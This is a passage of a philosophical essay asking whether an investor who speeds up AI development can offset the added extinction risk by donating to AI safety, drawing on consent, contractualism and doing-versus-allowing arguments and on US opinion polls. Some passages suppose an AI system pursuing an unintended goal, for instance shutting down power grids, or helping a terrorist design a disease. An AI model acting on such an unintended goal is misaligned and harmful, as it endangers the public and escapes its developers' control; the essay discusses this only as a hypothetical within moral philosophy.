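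Bringing powerful systems sooner makes the problem worse, because research that would have been ready for a system in 2031 may not be ready for the same system in 2028. Mara would do better to choose a gift that works quickly. She could pay outside experts to test the company's next system before its release, or support a campaign for a rule that takes effect before then. She could also fund researchers who already have a promising method and need money to apply it. The gift has to lower the danger in time, whenever she makes it. A donation she plans now and makes next year could still do so, while a slower one made today could be too late.

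This also makes it risky to invest first and give later from the profits. Mara may intend to sell her shares in ten years and give the proceeds to AI safety, but if the systems her money sped up come into use before then, people will have faced the added risk before she gives anything. On Byrne's view, a large gift at that point would still do a lot of good, but it would not offset the risk.

### The mercenary's bulletproof vest

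The case of Carolina, the mercenary who fires into the air above a crowd and then throws the crowd her bulletproof vest, seems to show that restoring everyone's prospects is not enough. John and colleagues use the case against ex ante theories, which judge an act by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. They add that her acts have the same causal structure as ordinary carbon offsets, so any principled theory that gives weight to constraints and condemns her acts must condemn those offsets too.

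Byrne can reply that Carolina kills whoever her bullets hit. Her vest excuses her no more than stopping somebody else's bullet excused Annie. A passenger who emits carbon, by contrast, only raises the risk that a storm will kill someone. This difference is a principled reason to condemn Carolina and permit carbon offsets, so John and colleagues' claim looks too strong. They are right that she would still act wrongly if the crowd were ten billion people and her bullets took a complicated path, but that is because she would still be killing.

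Her intentions don't explain the difference. If she had fired to celebrate a birthday, with no wish to hurt anyone, and then thrown the vest, she would still have wronged the person her bullet killed. A better test of Byrne's reply is a case in which she doesn't fire. She gives another mercenary a more accurate rifle, then throws her vest into the crowd, which returns each civilian's chance of dying to what it was before. By Byrne's thesis, she has wronged none of them. Many people would still condemn her, but perhaps for helping a murderer rather than for what she did to anyone's prospects. Deigan allows for a separate duty not to be complicit in wrongdoing by profiting from it. If Mara's company is acting recklessly, Mara may violate that duty by owning its shares, even if her gift cancels the added risk.

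John and colleagues also imagine an inventor's machine so intricate that nobody can follow its workings. Pressing its button causes a random person in a nearby town to die painfully. They use the example to argue that people can do harm through a mechanism they can't predict. Byrne can agree, because the machine was harmless until someone created the danger by pressing the button. But suppose the machine was already running, with a 50 per cent chance of killing somebody. A visitor pulls a lever that raises the chance to 60 per cent, then loosens a gear that brings it back to 50 before the machine finishes. If the machine then kills someone, it is hard to see what complaint the victim's family could have against her that they wouldn't have against a visitor who touched nothing.

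AI development looks more like the machine that was already running, since many companies were building powerful systems before Mara bought any shares. But Carolina's colleagues were also firing at the crowd before she joined in, and nobody would say she had only added to an existing danger. She differs from the visitor because one of her bullets can kill somebody. An engineer who trains the system that causes a catastrophe might be closer to Carolina, while a shareholder or a paying customer seems closer to the visitor.

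## The view that people exposed without consent keep their complaint

Suppose a neighbour takes Rosa's car for an afternoon without asking, then brings it back undamaged with a full tank and $100 on the seat. Rosa is better off than if he had left it alone. She can still complain, because the car was hers and he should have asked.

The argument from consent applies the same thought to danger. People have a claim not to be put at risk of death without agreeing to it, and almost nobody has agreed to the risk from AI. Donating to AI safety may lower the risk, but it doesn't get anybody's agreement. If this is right, Rosa has a complaint against Mara even if Mara's gift comes in time and returns Rosa's chance of death to exactly 2 per cent.

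### Russell's revolver and Häggström's taxi

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a leading textbook on AI, has made this complaint about AI companies. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). *Stuart Russell*, TeamDay's summary of a podcast interview, reports his complaint that they are playing "without our permission". In another interview, described in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he said that the heads of these companies put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 per cent and go on building anyway.

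Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 per cent chance of killing all four people in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. Altman had much more to offer than five minutes, but he was risking eight billion lives, nobody could say what the odds were, and he had asked almost none of the people at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

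Russell and Häggström's complaint is stronger against the companies than against Mara, and neither was writing about donors. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages, while Mara adds a one-in-a-billion risk. But Russell thinks the heads of the companies would like to stop and can't do so alone, because their investors would remove them. Mara is an investor, so if he is right, she adds slightly to the pressure that keeps the companies from waiting for permission.

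### Whether a risk that comes to nothing wrongs anyone

Suppose a man plays a round of Russian roulette on Rosa while she sleeps. The chamber is empty and she never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her, even though she lost nothing.

Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that people who have a right against harm also have a right against the risk of harm. Someone who shares her doubt can still condemn the man as reckless, but not for violating a right of Rosa's. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks there is a right against risk, because imposing a risk on someone takes away some of their safe options. He compares it to laying a trap, which leaves a walker with fewer safe paths than she thinks she has, even if she happens to miss it.

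If Oberdiek is right, Mara's gift might repair the damage her investment did. Someone who sets one trap in a field and removes another may leave a walker with as many safe paths as before, though not the same ones.

David McCarthy also defends a right against risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, counts him and Robert Nozick among the philosophers who have proposed that compensation can make imposing a risk permissible. Nozick defines compensation as full if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. If only Rosa's prospects matter, Mara's gift meets that standard. Nozick also saw that compensation can't remove every burden, since people may fear an injury even when they know they would be fully compensated for it.

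Whether risk alone can violate a right matters more for extinction than for most harms. If only actual harm violates a right, Mara violates nobody's rights unless the catastrophe happens, and then nobody is left to complain. Anyone who wants to use the argument from consent to restrain people beforehand must hold that the risk itself wrongs those who face it.

### Why a right against all risk would forbid driving

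If people had a right against every risk they had not agreed to, Rosa could not drive her bus until every pedestrian on her route had agreed. Elizabeth Ashford, whom Endörfer quotes, says that avoiding all such risks would be "extremely burdensome". Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off events that end in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

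A defender of the right can say it applies only above some level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2 per cent. Häggström doesn't state his. He calculates that a model with a one in a million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average, but he is wary of treating such calculations as decisive when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous.

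Häggström also warns against applying a threshold to one release at a time. If each new model had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. The same problem arises with investors. An added risk of one in a billion is below any threshold that lets Rosa drive a bus, but if 20 million investors each added that much, together they would raise her chance of death by about 2 percentage points. A threshold therefore has to apply to the total risk, and an investor who offsets doesn't add to it.

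Other defenders look at who benefits. In an example from Aaron James, ambulances that ignore traffic rules put everyone in slightly more danger, but anyone might need one some day, so letting them do this is in everyone's interest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes more generally that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic roughly fits, since Rosa and other people on the road endanger each other and they all get to travel. Mara's investment fits less well, because she and Rosa are in equal danger from AI but only Mara gets the profit. Mara's gift removes most of that unfairness, because Rosa no longer bears any extra risk for Mara's benefit.

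People also put up with the dangers of traffic because legislators set speed limits that apply to everyone, and voters can replace those legislators. Rosa has no such influence over an AI company in California, and Mara's gift doesn't give Rosa any.

### What Mara could justify to Rosa

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, is a more exact way to decide which risks people may impose. Under this theory, an act is wrong, roughly, if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each person can appeal only to her own burdens, and nobody may add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. In Endörfer's example, killing a man called Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort would be wrong, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

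Contractualists disagree about which risks people may impose on others. In a case that Endörfer simplifies from Ashford, some people fly, while others never do but live under the flight paths, where falling aeroplane parts occasionally injure somebody. Ex ante contractualists, who include Johann Frick, compare people's prospects before anyone knows whom the parts will hit. They permit air travel because each person on the ground has only a tiny chance of injury, which is a smaller burden than having to give up flying. Ex post contractualists compare how people will fare once the accidents have happened. They forbid air travel unless the victims receive enough compensation, because somebody is almost certain to suffer a terrible injury, which is a larger burden than any passenger would bear by staying at home.

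#### Mara's case ex ante

At one cent for a one in a billion risk of death, Rosa's complaint about the investment is worth a cent, but Mara might lose thousands of dollars by not investing. Under ex ante contractualism, nobody may add up the complaints of 8.3 billion people, so the view seems to let Mara invest without giving anything.

But contractualists assess general principles rather than single acts. Suppose Rosa's whole 2 per cent risk of death comes from people who invest as Mara does. Valued at the same rate, that risk costs her $200,000, which is more than most investors expect to gain, so she could reasonably reject a principle that lets everyone invest freely. She would have much less reason to reject a principle that lets people invest only if they cancel the risk they add, since her chance of death would not rise. Endörfer reports a similar argument from Yunmeng Cai that people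 can reject a risky practice if a safer version would bring similar benefits.

This is probably the best argument for offsets that someone who believes in individual complaints could give. It makes the gift a condition of investing, and it explains why Mara owes something even though she adds very little to Rosa's risk. It works only if the gifts cancel the risk when millions of people make them.

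#### Mara's case ex post

The ex post verdict depends on whether AI would kill people separately or all at once. Suppose Mara's investment gives each of 8.3 billion people an independent one in a billion chance of dying in an accident. The chance that at least one of them dies is then more than 99.9 per cent. Somebody will almost certainly die so that Mara can profit, and an ex post contractualist would forbid the investment.

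A gift that saves about eight other people would not change this. Endörfer allows ex post contractualists to count numbers when the burdens on each side are comparable, so he would permit ambulances to speed if that saved two people for each one killed. But here the numbers are equal, and Mara can save the eight without investing.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone at once, the chance that anyone dies because of Mara is only one in a billion. Endörfer holds that a complaint has its full weight only when the harm is foreseeable. He first explains foreseeability as each person's risk being roughly one divided by the number of people exposed, and then as a probability near one that somebody suffers the harm. Mara's investment meets the first description, since each person's risk of one in a billion is greater than one in 8.3 billion, but it fails the second, which he seems to rely on. Ex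 post contractualists could then discount the complaint because the harm is unlikely, and reach a verdict close to the ex ante one.

It is odd that a theory meant to protect victims whom nobody can identify in advance gives stronger grounds for objecting to eight almost certain deaths than to a small chance of eight billion. To object to extinction risk, ex post contractualists would have to lower the threshold when the number of possible deaths is very large, but then their judgment would depend on the number of deaths, which contractualists generally try to avoid.

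#### Whose complaints count

Contractualism also limits which objections to extinction count. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four: extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two, because only those are complaints an existing person could make about her own life. Her critics reply that nothing in contractualism prevents possible future people from having a claim to exist.

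If Finneron-Burns is right, Mara has to answer only to people who exist or will exist anyway. That is easier than what she would have to do under netting if the loss of all future lives also counted.

### Paying in advance and paying afterwards

Endörfer's main concern is what people owe to the victims of a permissible risk. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to a falling aeroplane part. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of such an injury, and $500,000 would make up for the injury. An airline could pay $500,000 to each victim or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. The expected payment per person is the same, so an ex ante contractualist has no clear reason to prefer the first scheme. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already received his 50 cents.

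Ex ante contractualists could reply that people would insist on payment after the injury because they fear being left without help or dislike gambles. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger payment in advance would overcome both objections, and Jeb would still be left with very little. He also argues that a general duty to help the injured does not solve the problem. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb still loses his livelihood. If it is generous enough to restore what he lost, ex post contractualists can permit flying too, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

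Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so any compensation for that risk has to be given in advance, regardless of what happens later. Endörfer thinks this kind of compensation is callous. The objection doesn't apply to Mara's gift in quite the same way, because the gift, if it works, lowers the chance of the catastrophe, as an extra inspection lowers the chance that parts will fall off an aeroplane. Giving Rosa a few cents would leave her in danger. Endörfer treats precautions and compensation as different ways of improving Jeb's prospects, and a precaution is the better one where the harm is death.

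Some conduct remains wrong no matter how good the precautions or compensation are. Endörfer imagines a principle that would let people aim a revolver with five bullets in six chambers at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, as long as they pay in full for any injury. Everyone could reject this principle, even if the payment made up for the wound. He borrows Rahul Kumar's explanation that people have reasons to object to certain kinds of treatment, such as threats to their autonomy, apart from any loss they suffer. If compensation were always enough, it would become, in Peter Railton's words, "a toll one must pay in order to get on with it".

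### A right to a say

The neighbour who borrowed Rosa's car respected her right not to be left worse off but violated her right to decide whether to lend it. The argument from consent similarly combines a right against having one's prospects worsened with a right to a say over danger. If Mara's gift restores Rosa's chance of survival before the danger arrives, Mara respects the first right. But the gift can't satisfy the second, because it gives Rosa no more influence over what happens.

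The right to a say can't cover everything that might kill someone. Suppose a baker replaces his old gas oven with a new one that is just as likely to explode. He has removed one danger and created another, but nobody thinks he needs the whole street's permission. Now suppose a laboratory moves in next door with a store of explosives, and pays to fireproof the other shops so that the total risk of fire stays the same. The neighbours would expect to be consulted, because the laboratory, unlike the new oven, changes what sort of street they live in.

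An AI company trying to build systems more capable than people looks more like the laboratory. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who told the Associated Press about his fears for his job and about films in which robots kill everybody. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He is complaining that he has no say, and that would be just as true if investors had offset every dollar they invested.

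Mara's own case is harder to judge. Her one purchase of shares changes the world about as much as the baker's oven changes the street, so requiring a worldwide vote on it seems excessive. If Rosa has a right to a say, she probably holds it against the companies and the governments that could restrain them. Mara's fault would then be helping to pay for an undertaking that should have had permission and didn't. A donation doesn't remove that fault, but the fault is smaller than that of putting eight billion people in danger on her own.

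### Tacit consent, children and future people

Using AI does not amount to tacit consent to the risk from later systems. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that 48 per cent of American voters used AI at least once a month, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not thereby accepted a chance that later systems will kill her. Tacit consent also requires a way to refuse. David Hume objected to similar claims about governments that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. If Rosa stopped using chatbots tomorrow, her risk would stay almost the same.

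More than two billion of the people Mara endangers are children. Parents can consent for a child, but ordinarily only to risks that serve the child's own interests, such as those of an operation. A mother can't sell a stranger the right to endanger her daughter, even for a fair price. People not yet born can't consent either, and smaller AI disasters could harm them even if extinction could not. But requiring their permission for every act that might affect them would rule out even ordinary projects, such as building a road.

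It seems more reasonable to protect children and future people with the right not to have their prospects made worse, which they can have even though they can't speak for themselves. For them, a donation that lowers the risk in time may be all that anyone can ask of Mara. Adults who can give or refuse consent can also object that nobody asked them.

### Whether people would agree if they understood the benefits

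A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed to the operation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives reasons to think that people would likewise gain from AI far more capable than humans, even if it were very dangerous. He thinks building such a system is more like "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette, which is Russell's comparison. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within a few decades.

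In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence succeeded, its medicine might keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. If success gave people only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be a third. In his more complicated models, which allow for safety research, the best course is often to move quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full use.

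At 170,000 deaths a day, about eight people die every four seconds. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, an investment that brought it four seconds closer would save about as many people as Mara's is expected to kill. The benefit would be smaller than this, because new medicine would not reach everyone on the first day and she would have to multiply it by the chance that the system works safely. Still, anyone who counts the danger that Mara adds should also count the deaths she might prevent. A donation that cancels the danger by delaying AI could also remove some of that benefit.

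These benefits vary from person to person. Suppose a year's delay would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A man of 85 might have a one in ten chance of dying during that year, so he is better off if the system arrives now. A healthy child of ten is very unlikely to die in that time and is better off waiting. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from speed than young and comfortable people. This makes it hard to say what people in general would agree to, since old and young people might give different answers even if they were all well informed.

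People exposed without consent might also care about things that Bostrom's calculations leave out. One objection in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that people want their children to live and the world not to end, as well as more years for themselves. Bostrom does consider affection between generations, but thinks it roughly cancels out, because the young also love people who are close to death. He leaves the value of future generations for later work, and adds that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy.

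In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life. He thinks it would be paternalistic to override them because they had misunderstood their own interests. Bostrom notes several reasons why people's stated preferences might differ from their interests, including mistakes about the risk and concern for grandchildren and future generations, but only the mistakes are a reason to discount what people say.

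The surgical comparison also supports Häggström's position more than Bostrom's. Even if a surgeon is right that an operation would lengthen a patient's life, the surgeon should not perform it if the patient is awake and refuses. Hypothetical consent can substitute for actual consent when nobody can ask the patient, but people can ask Rosa.

### Majorities and minorities

If each person had a veto, any one of the world's 8.3 billion people could stop AI development. Häggström reports Hansson's dilemma about extending informed consent from medicine to large projects. Giving everyone a veto would halt almost all such projects, but requiring anything less than unanimous agreement would leave some people unable to opt out, and Hansson thinks that no longer counts as informed consent. Pak-Hang Wong has discussed the same problem for geoengineering, which would deliberately change the climate for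 everyone.

Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he calls the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable demand. No institution could currently collect that agreement. Rosa votes in Peru, but the companies she has most reason to worry about are governed mainly by American law.

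A majority vote would also leave a minority exposed against its will. People who lose an ordinary vote can try to reverse the decision at the next one, but they could not reverse an extinction, so a bare majority seems too little for this choice. But a minority that blocked AI would also be deciding for everybody, including sick people it might have saved. Whether that is as bad depends partly on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, since someone who refuses to build a cure has not caused the disease.

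### What people say when pollsters ask

Most of the recent opinion polls come from the United States, which has only about 4 per cent of the world's population. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports one poll, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down its main result. The institute campaigns on the issue, and published the poll alongside a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it was safe. News organisations have since run polls too, including CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and a Reuters/Ipsos survey described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

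| Poll | Sample | What it asked, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered US voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful; about 20% rapid |
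| CBS News and YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Views on slowing or stopping AI | Slow down; very few want a complete stop |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good; 13% bad; the rest unsure or no answer |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

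Question wording affects the results, as Fox News acknowledges. Its question offered two choices, and one included managing the risks, which few people would oppose. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, about a third of people chose neither. The Future of Life Institute asked about "superhuman" systems, while CBS asked about AI in general, which may be why 30 per cent said never in the first poll and very few wanted to stop in the second. There is therefore stronger evidence that people agree AI is moving too fast than that they agree on what to do about it.

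Even so, these results make it hard to claim that Americans have tacitly accepted the current pace. They also count against the idea that people would welcome speed if they knew about the benefits, since most people in the CBS survey think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. A fuller analysis by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority expect somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway. That expectation doesn't amount to permission, and people who think a danger is inevitable may be the ones who feel most strongly that they have no say.

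A poll result can't count as anyone's consent. If 64 per cent had said that AI was developing at the right speed, the other 36 per cent would not have agreed to anything, nor would people in places the poll didn't cover, such as Lima. The people who answered were giving an opinion, not making a decision, and the questions in the table don't cover what chance of death they would accept. But refusal needs less evidence than consent. A surgeon needs a clear yes from the particular patient before operating, but even an informal no is enough to show that he doesn't have consent.

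It is also unclear whose consent would count. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president, but none of these could consent on Rosa's behalf.

Mara could give her money to people trying to change that, for example by campaigning for an international agreement that voters in many countries would have to approve. She would then be taking the right to a say more seriously than if she funded only technical research. But the people exposed to the risk still would not have consented, because Mara would already own the shares, and if the campaign led to a vote, the voters might say no.

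## Whether speeding up AI counts as doing harm

The constraint against doing harm does not apply to someone who only allows it. If Mara's investment doesn't count as doing harm, even the strict view permits her to make up for it with a gift. Buying the shares was clearly an act, but an act that leads to a death isn't always an act of doing harm, as when the woman sent her friend to the shops but did not run over the pedestrian herself.

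Many people play a part in an AI company, and some are much closer than Mara to any deaths it causes. A company might train and release a system that then either goes wrong by itself, perhaps by shutting down power grids to pursue a goal nobody intended, or helps a terrorist design a disease.

| Participant | Act | What else has to happen before anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Trains and releases the system | The system goes wrong, or somebody misuses it |
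| An engineer | Makes the training work | Managers release the system, and it goes wrong or somebody misuses it |
| An investor | Buys new shares | Managers spend the money on training, engineers do the work, and the rest follows as for the engineer |
| A subscriber | Pays $20 a month | The fee, or new investment that it attracts, pays for training, and the rest follows as for the investor |

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) describes a test from Woollard's later work that helps with these cases. Someone does harm only if an unbroken sequence of facts leads from her behaviour to the harm. Roughly, each link must be something present, such as a rolling boulder, not something absent, such as a wall nobody built. The main exception is that the absence of a barrier can count as a link if the barrier belonged to the victim.

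### The company and its engineers

If the system goes wrong by itself, the sequence from the company to the deaths looks unbroken. The company might object that nobody understands what happens inside the system. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a stage magician whose box contains a machine with millions of parts. Nobody knows how it works, only that pressing a button on top will leave a person in the front row dead. Anyone who presses the button clearly kills that person.

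The company might also object that the AI made the fatal choice. In an example from Kamm, a town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian if that is the only way to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everybody in the town might be more likely to survive with this ambulance than without it. MacAskill and Mogensen still think the town must not buy it, for the same reason that a human driver must not run over the pedestrian, so the AI's choice does not seem to excuse the buyers.

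That ambulance does what its buyers expect, whereas a system with an unintended aim does what its developers hoped it wouldn't. This difference affects how much we blame the developers, but probably not whether they did harm. A man who lets a tiger loose in a street has harmed whoever it kills, even if he hoped it would hurt no one. The fact that customers set the system to work doesn't keep the company from doing harm either. In one of Byrne's cases, a stagehand loads a prop gun with live rounds and an unsuspecting actor fires it, and Byrne says that the stagehand kills.

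The terrorist is a harder case, because he knows what he is doing. Foot thought that having someone killed is morally much the same as killing him, but the company didn't ask for anyone's death. MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing the dictator will use them to murder civilians. They think the trader should refuse, and that the doing/allowing distinction explains why, even though the dictator does the killing. Quinn suggested an exemption for harm that is remote from what an agent does and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing. A company that sells to the public without knowing which customers are dangerous has a better claim to that exemption than the arms trader. So it less clearly does harm when a terrorist misuses its system than when the system goes wrong by itself.

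An engineer is one decision further from the harm than her managers, who choose whether to release the system. But they are carrying out the plan she was working on. If one soldier loads a cannon and another fires it at a town, both have done harm. The number of engineers also makes little difference. If five people push a boulder onto a house and four could have moved it, none of the five merely allowed the house to be crushed. This reasoning applies to engineers who make the system more powerful, but hardly to someone who maintains the payroll software.

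### The investor and the subscriber

Every step from Mara to the deaths could be something that happens, rather than something that fails to happen: she pays, the company buys computers, engineers train a system, and managers release it. But several of these steps depend on other people's free decisions. Unruh notes that Woollard and Bennett both leave some harms of this kind outside the doing/allowing distinction. Mara might then be better described as enabling harm.

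Enabling can be very bad, as the arms trader shows. But a commenter on the forum post *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* pointed out that people who would blame an arms trader don't blame every supplier whose goods made some murder possible. Mara is somewhere between the two. She knows her money may contribute to a catastrophe, but nobody at her company is planning one. Quinn's exemption doesn't settle her case. It requires wrongdoing by somebody closer to the harm, so Mara would, oddly, have a better excuse for funding a reckless company than a careful one.

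Unruh instead holds that the constraint covers a harm if it is close enough to the agent's act, which means that the agent intends it, could reasonably foresee it, or brings it about directly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the accident might not have happened without the doctor who cured the driver's illness or the boss who told the pedestrian to come in early. The doctor and the boss did not do harm, because neither could have foreseen the accident. Mara does foresee a risk, so Unruh's constraint seems to cover her investment.

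Foreseeability alone seems too broad a standard for doing harm, though. A car dealer who has sold 20,000 cars can be fairly sure that some of her customers will injure people, but she does not injure those people herself. Mara is answerable for the risk she adds because she can foresee it, but that does not make her a killer, which fits Byrne's idea of a mere risk imposition.

A subscriber has an even stronger case for saying she did no more than that. Much of her fee pays for the computers that answer her questions, and some of its effect on AI development depends on how investors react to the company's revenue. Similarly, if a baker spends some of his profits on fireworks and sets them off, the people who bought his bread have not set off fireworks themselves.

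### Whether lost time is a missing barrier

Much of the danger in speeding up AI is that safeguards may not be ready. An investor could argue that the missing safeguard is a gap in the sequence leading from her investment to the harm, so she has only allowed the harm.

The argument fails if her money brings the dangerous system sooner. Suppose villagers are building a wall that will protect them from June onward, and a man pushes a boulder down the hill in March. He has done harm, and the unfinished wall doesn't excuse him. Now suppose he instead hires the villagers' masons to work on his own house, which delays the wall, and a natural rockfall kills somebody in June. By Woollard's test he probably allowed that death, since the masons' labour didn't belong to the victim.

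Most capabilities work is like pushing the boulder early, because it makes AI systems arrive sooner. A company that persuades safety researchers to work on capabilities instead is also hiring away the masons. An investor would have a good claim to have only allowed harm if her money raised salaries until safety researchers changed jobs but didn't make the systems arrive any sooner. It would be unusual for an investment to have only that effect.

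### Creating the danger or adding to it

Byrne's test for whether someone killed is whether they created the danger or only added to it. It gives similar results for most of these people. The company creates the danger from its own system, while Mara and the subscriber add to a danger that existed before they paid. The test is less useful for an engineer. The system would usually exist without her, so she seems only to have added to the danger, but the same is true of each person pushing the boulder. It seems better to ask what the engineers created together.

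Some investors create dangers too. Byrne gives the hard case of someone who persuades one person to play Russian roulette with another. By the test, the persuader seems to have created the danger, because there would have been no game without her. An early investor who persuades researchers to found an AI company, and pays for their first computers, looks more like the persuader than like Mara.

### "Someone else would have invested"

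Mara might say that another investor would have bought the shares if she hadn't. If there was a 90 per cent chance of this, and that investor's money would have had the same effect, her investment adds on average a tenth of what it seemed to add.

| Chance that someone else would have supplied the money | Expected deaths Mara adds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3 |
| 50% | 4.15 |
| 90% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0 |

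Under netting, the gift Mara needs to make shrinks in the same proportion. But her money still pays for the computers in every row, so her act is of the same kind. Unruh's account of harm explains how both can be true. It holds that people can harm others either by making a difference to whether they suffer harm or by contributing causally to the harm. Being replaceable reduces the difference Mara makes but not her causal contribution, which is what the doing/allowing distinction concerns.

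The arms trader is just as replaceable, because the dictator can buy the same weapons from a less scrupulous competitor. His refusal would save nobody, but most people think he should refuse anyway. The effects of replaceable people are also hard to add up. If 100 investors like Mara buy all the shares on offer, and 100 more are waiting to take their places, no single buyer made a difference, yet together their investments have added 830 expected deaths.

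The reason against a harmful act can still be weaker if someone else would have done the same harm. Unruh discusses an agent who can do some good only by harming a victim whom somebody else would otherwise harm in the same way. Unruh quotes Woollard, who thinks such an act needs much less justification because the victim would have been no better off without it. It may be permissible to kill a person who would have died anyway if this saves another life. Mara can offer only her profit as justification. Unruh adds that people can rarely be certain what would have happened otherwise. A victim might have escaped from the second attacker, and Mara's company might have found its next investor six months later, or not at all.

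The subscriber, who otherwise has the best excuse, is also the least able to use this defence. Another investor can take Mara's place when demand for a company's shares exceeds the supply, but if a subscriber cancels, the company usually just loses her fee. An AI company may be fairly replaceable if a rival would have built a similar system six months later. In that case, the company adds only the risk that comes from the system arriving six months earlier, but if its system kills people, the company has still done harm.

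### Tiny shares of an enormous harm

Subscribers are more likely to say that one fee is too small to matter. With the middle figures in Dickens's model, $240 a year in fees leads to $168 of extra spending by AI companies, out of a yearly total of $66 billion. Suppose that total raised everyone's chance of death by half a percentage point, with every dollar contributing equally. The subscriber would then add about one in 79 billion to each person's risk, or about a tenth of an expected death overall. The half-point is an invented figure, and a sceptic would use a much lower one. But if the danger is anywhere near that large, a subscription's tiny share of the total doesn't make it negligible.

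Some philosophers argue that a contribution too small for any victim to notice can't wrong anyone, though Byrne suspects it can. The argument is more plausible for pain than for death, because a thousandth of a headache may be nothing, while a small share of the risk of death is still a small chance of losing a whole life.

Having only a tiny share in speeding up AI doesn't show what kind of act someone has done, either. One engineer among a thousand has a small share in a project she carries out with her colleagues. Millions of subscribers have no such shared project, and most of them just want help with tasks like email. Byrne suspects that mere risk impositions are especially common where an act affects people only as part of a complex or collective system, and subscribing seems to fit that description.

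### The argument that the constraint forbids almost everything

A constraint that applies to Mara even though her effects depend on so many other people's decisions might apply to everyone else too, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue that it does. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds is enough for a different one of about 200 million sperm to fertilise the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do can then be traced back to the drive. Over the centuries, some of them will kill people in car accidents, and others will prevent deaths.

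The driver has no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents, but deontologists give more weight to causing a death than to preventing one. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine enchanted dice that save a life on a low roll and kill somebody on a high roll, with a dollar for whoever rolls them. Most deontologists would say that nobody may roll them. Suppose a trip to the supermarket eventually causes 100 deaths and prevents 100, and doing harm counts ten times as much as preventing it. The deaths then count 1,000 against the trip, and the rescues count only 100 in its favour. This apparently implies that people should do as little as they can, perhaps even sit still until they starve.

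MacAskill and Mogensen take this as a reason to doubt the usual constraints, not as advice. They think the best way for a deontologist to avoid paralysis is to devote her whole life to improving the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. That would permit Mara's gift but probably not her investment. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that preventing extinction also makes a long future full of suffering more likely. If so, a strict enough constraint against doing harm would forbid the gift too.

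### Whether the replies also excuse investors

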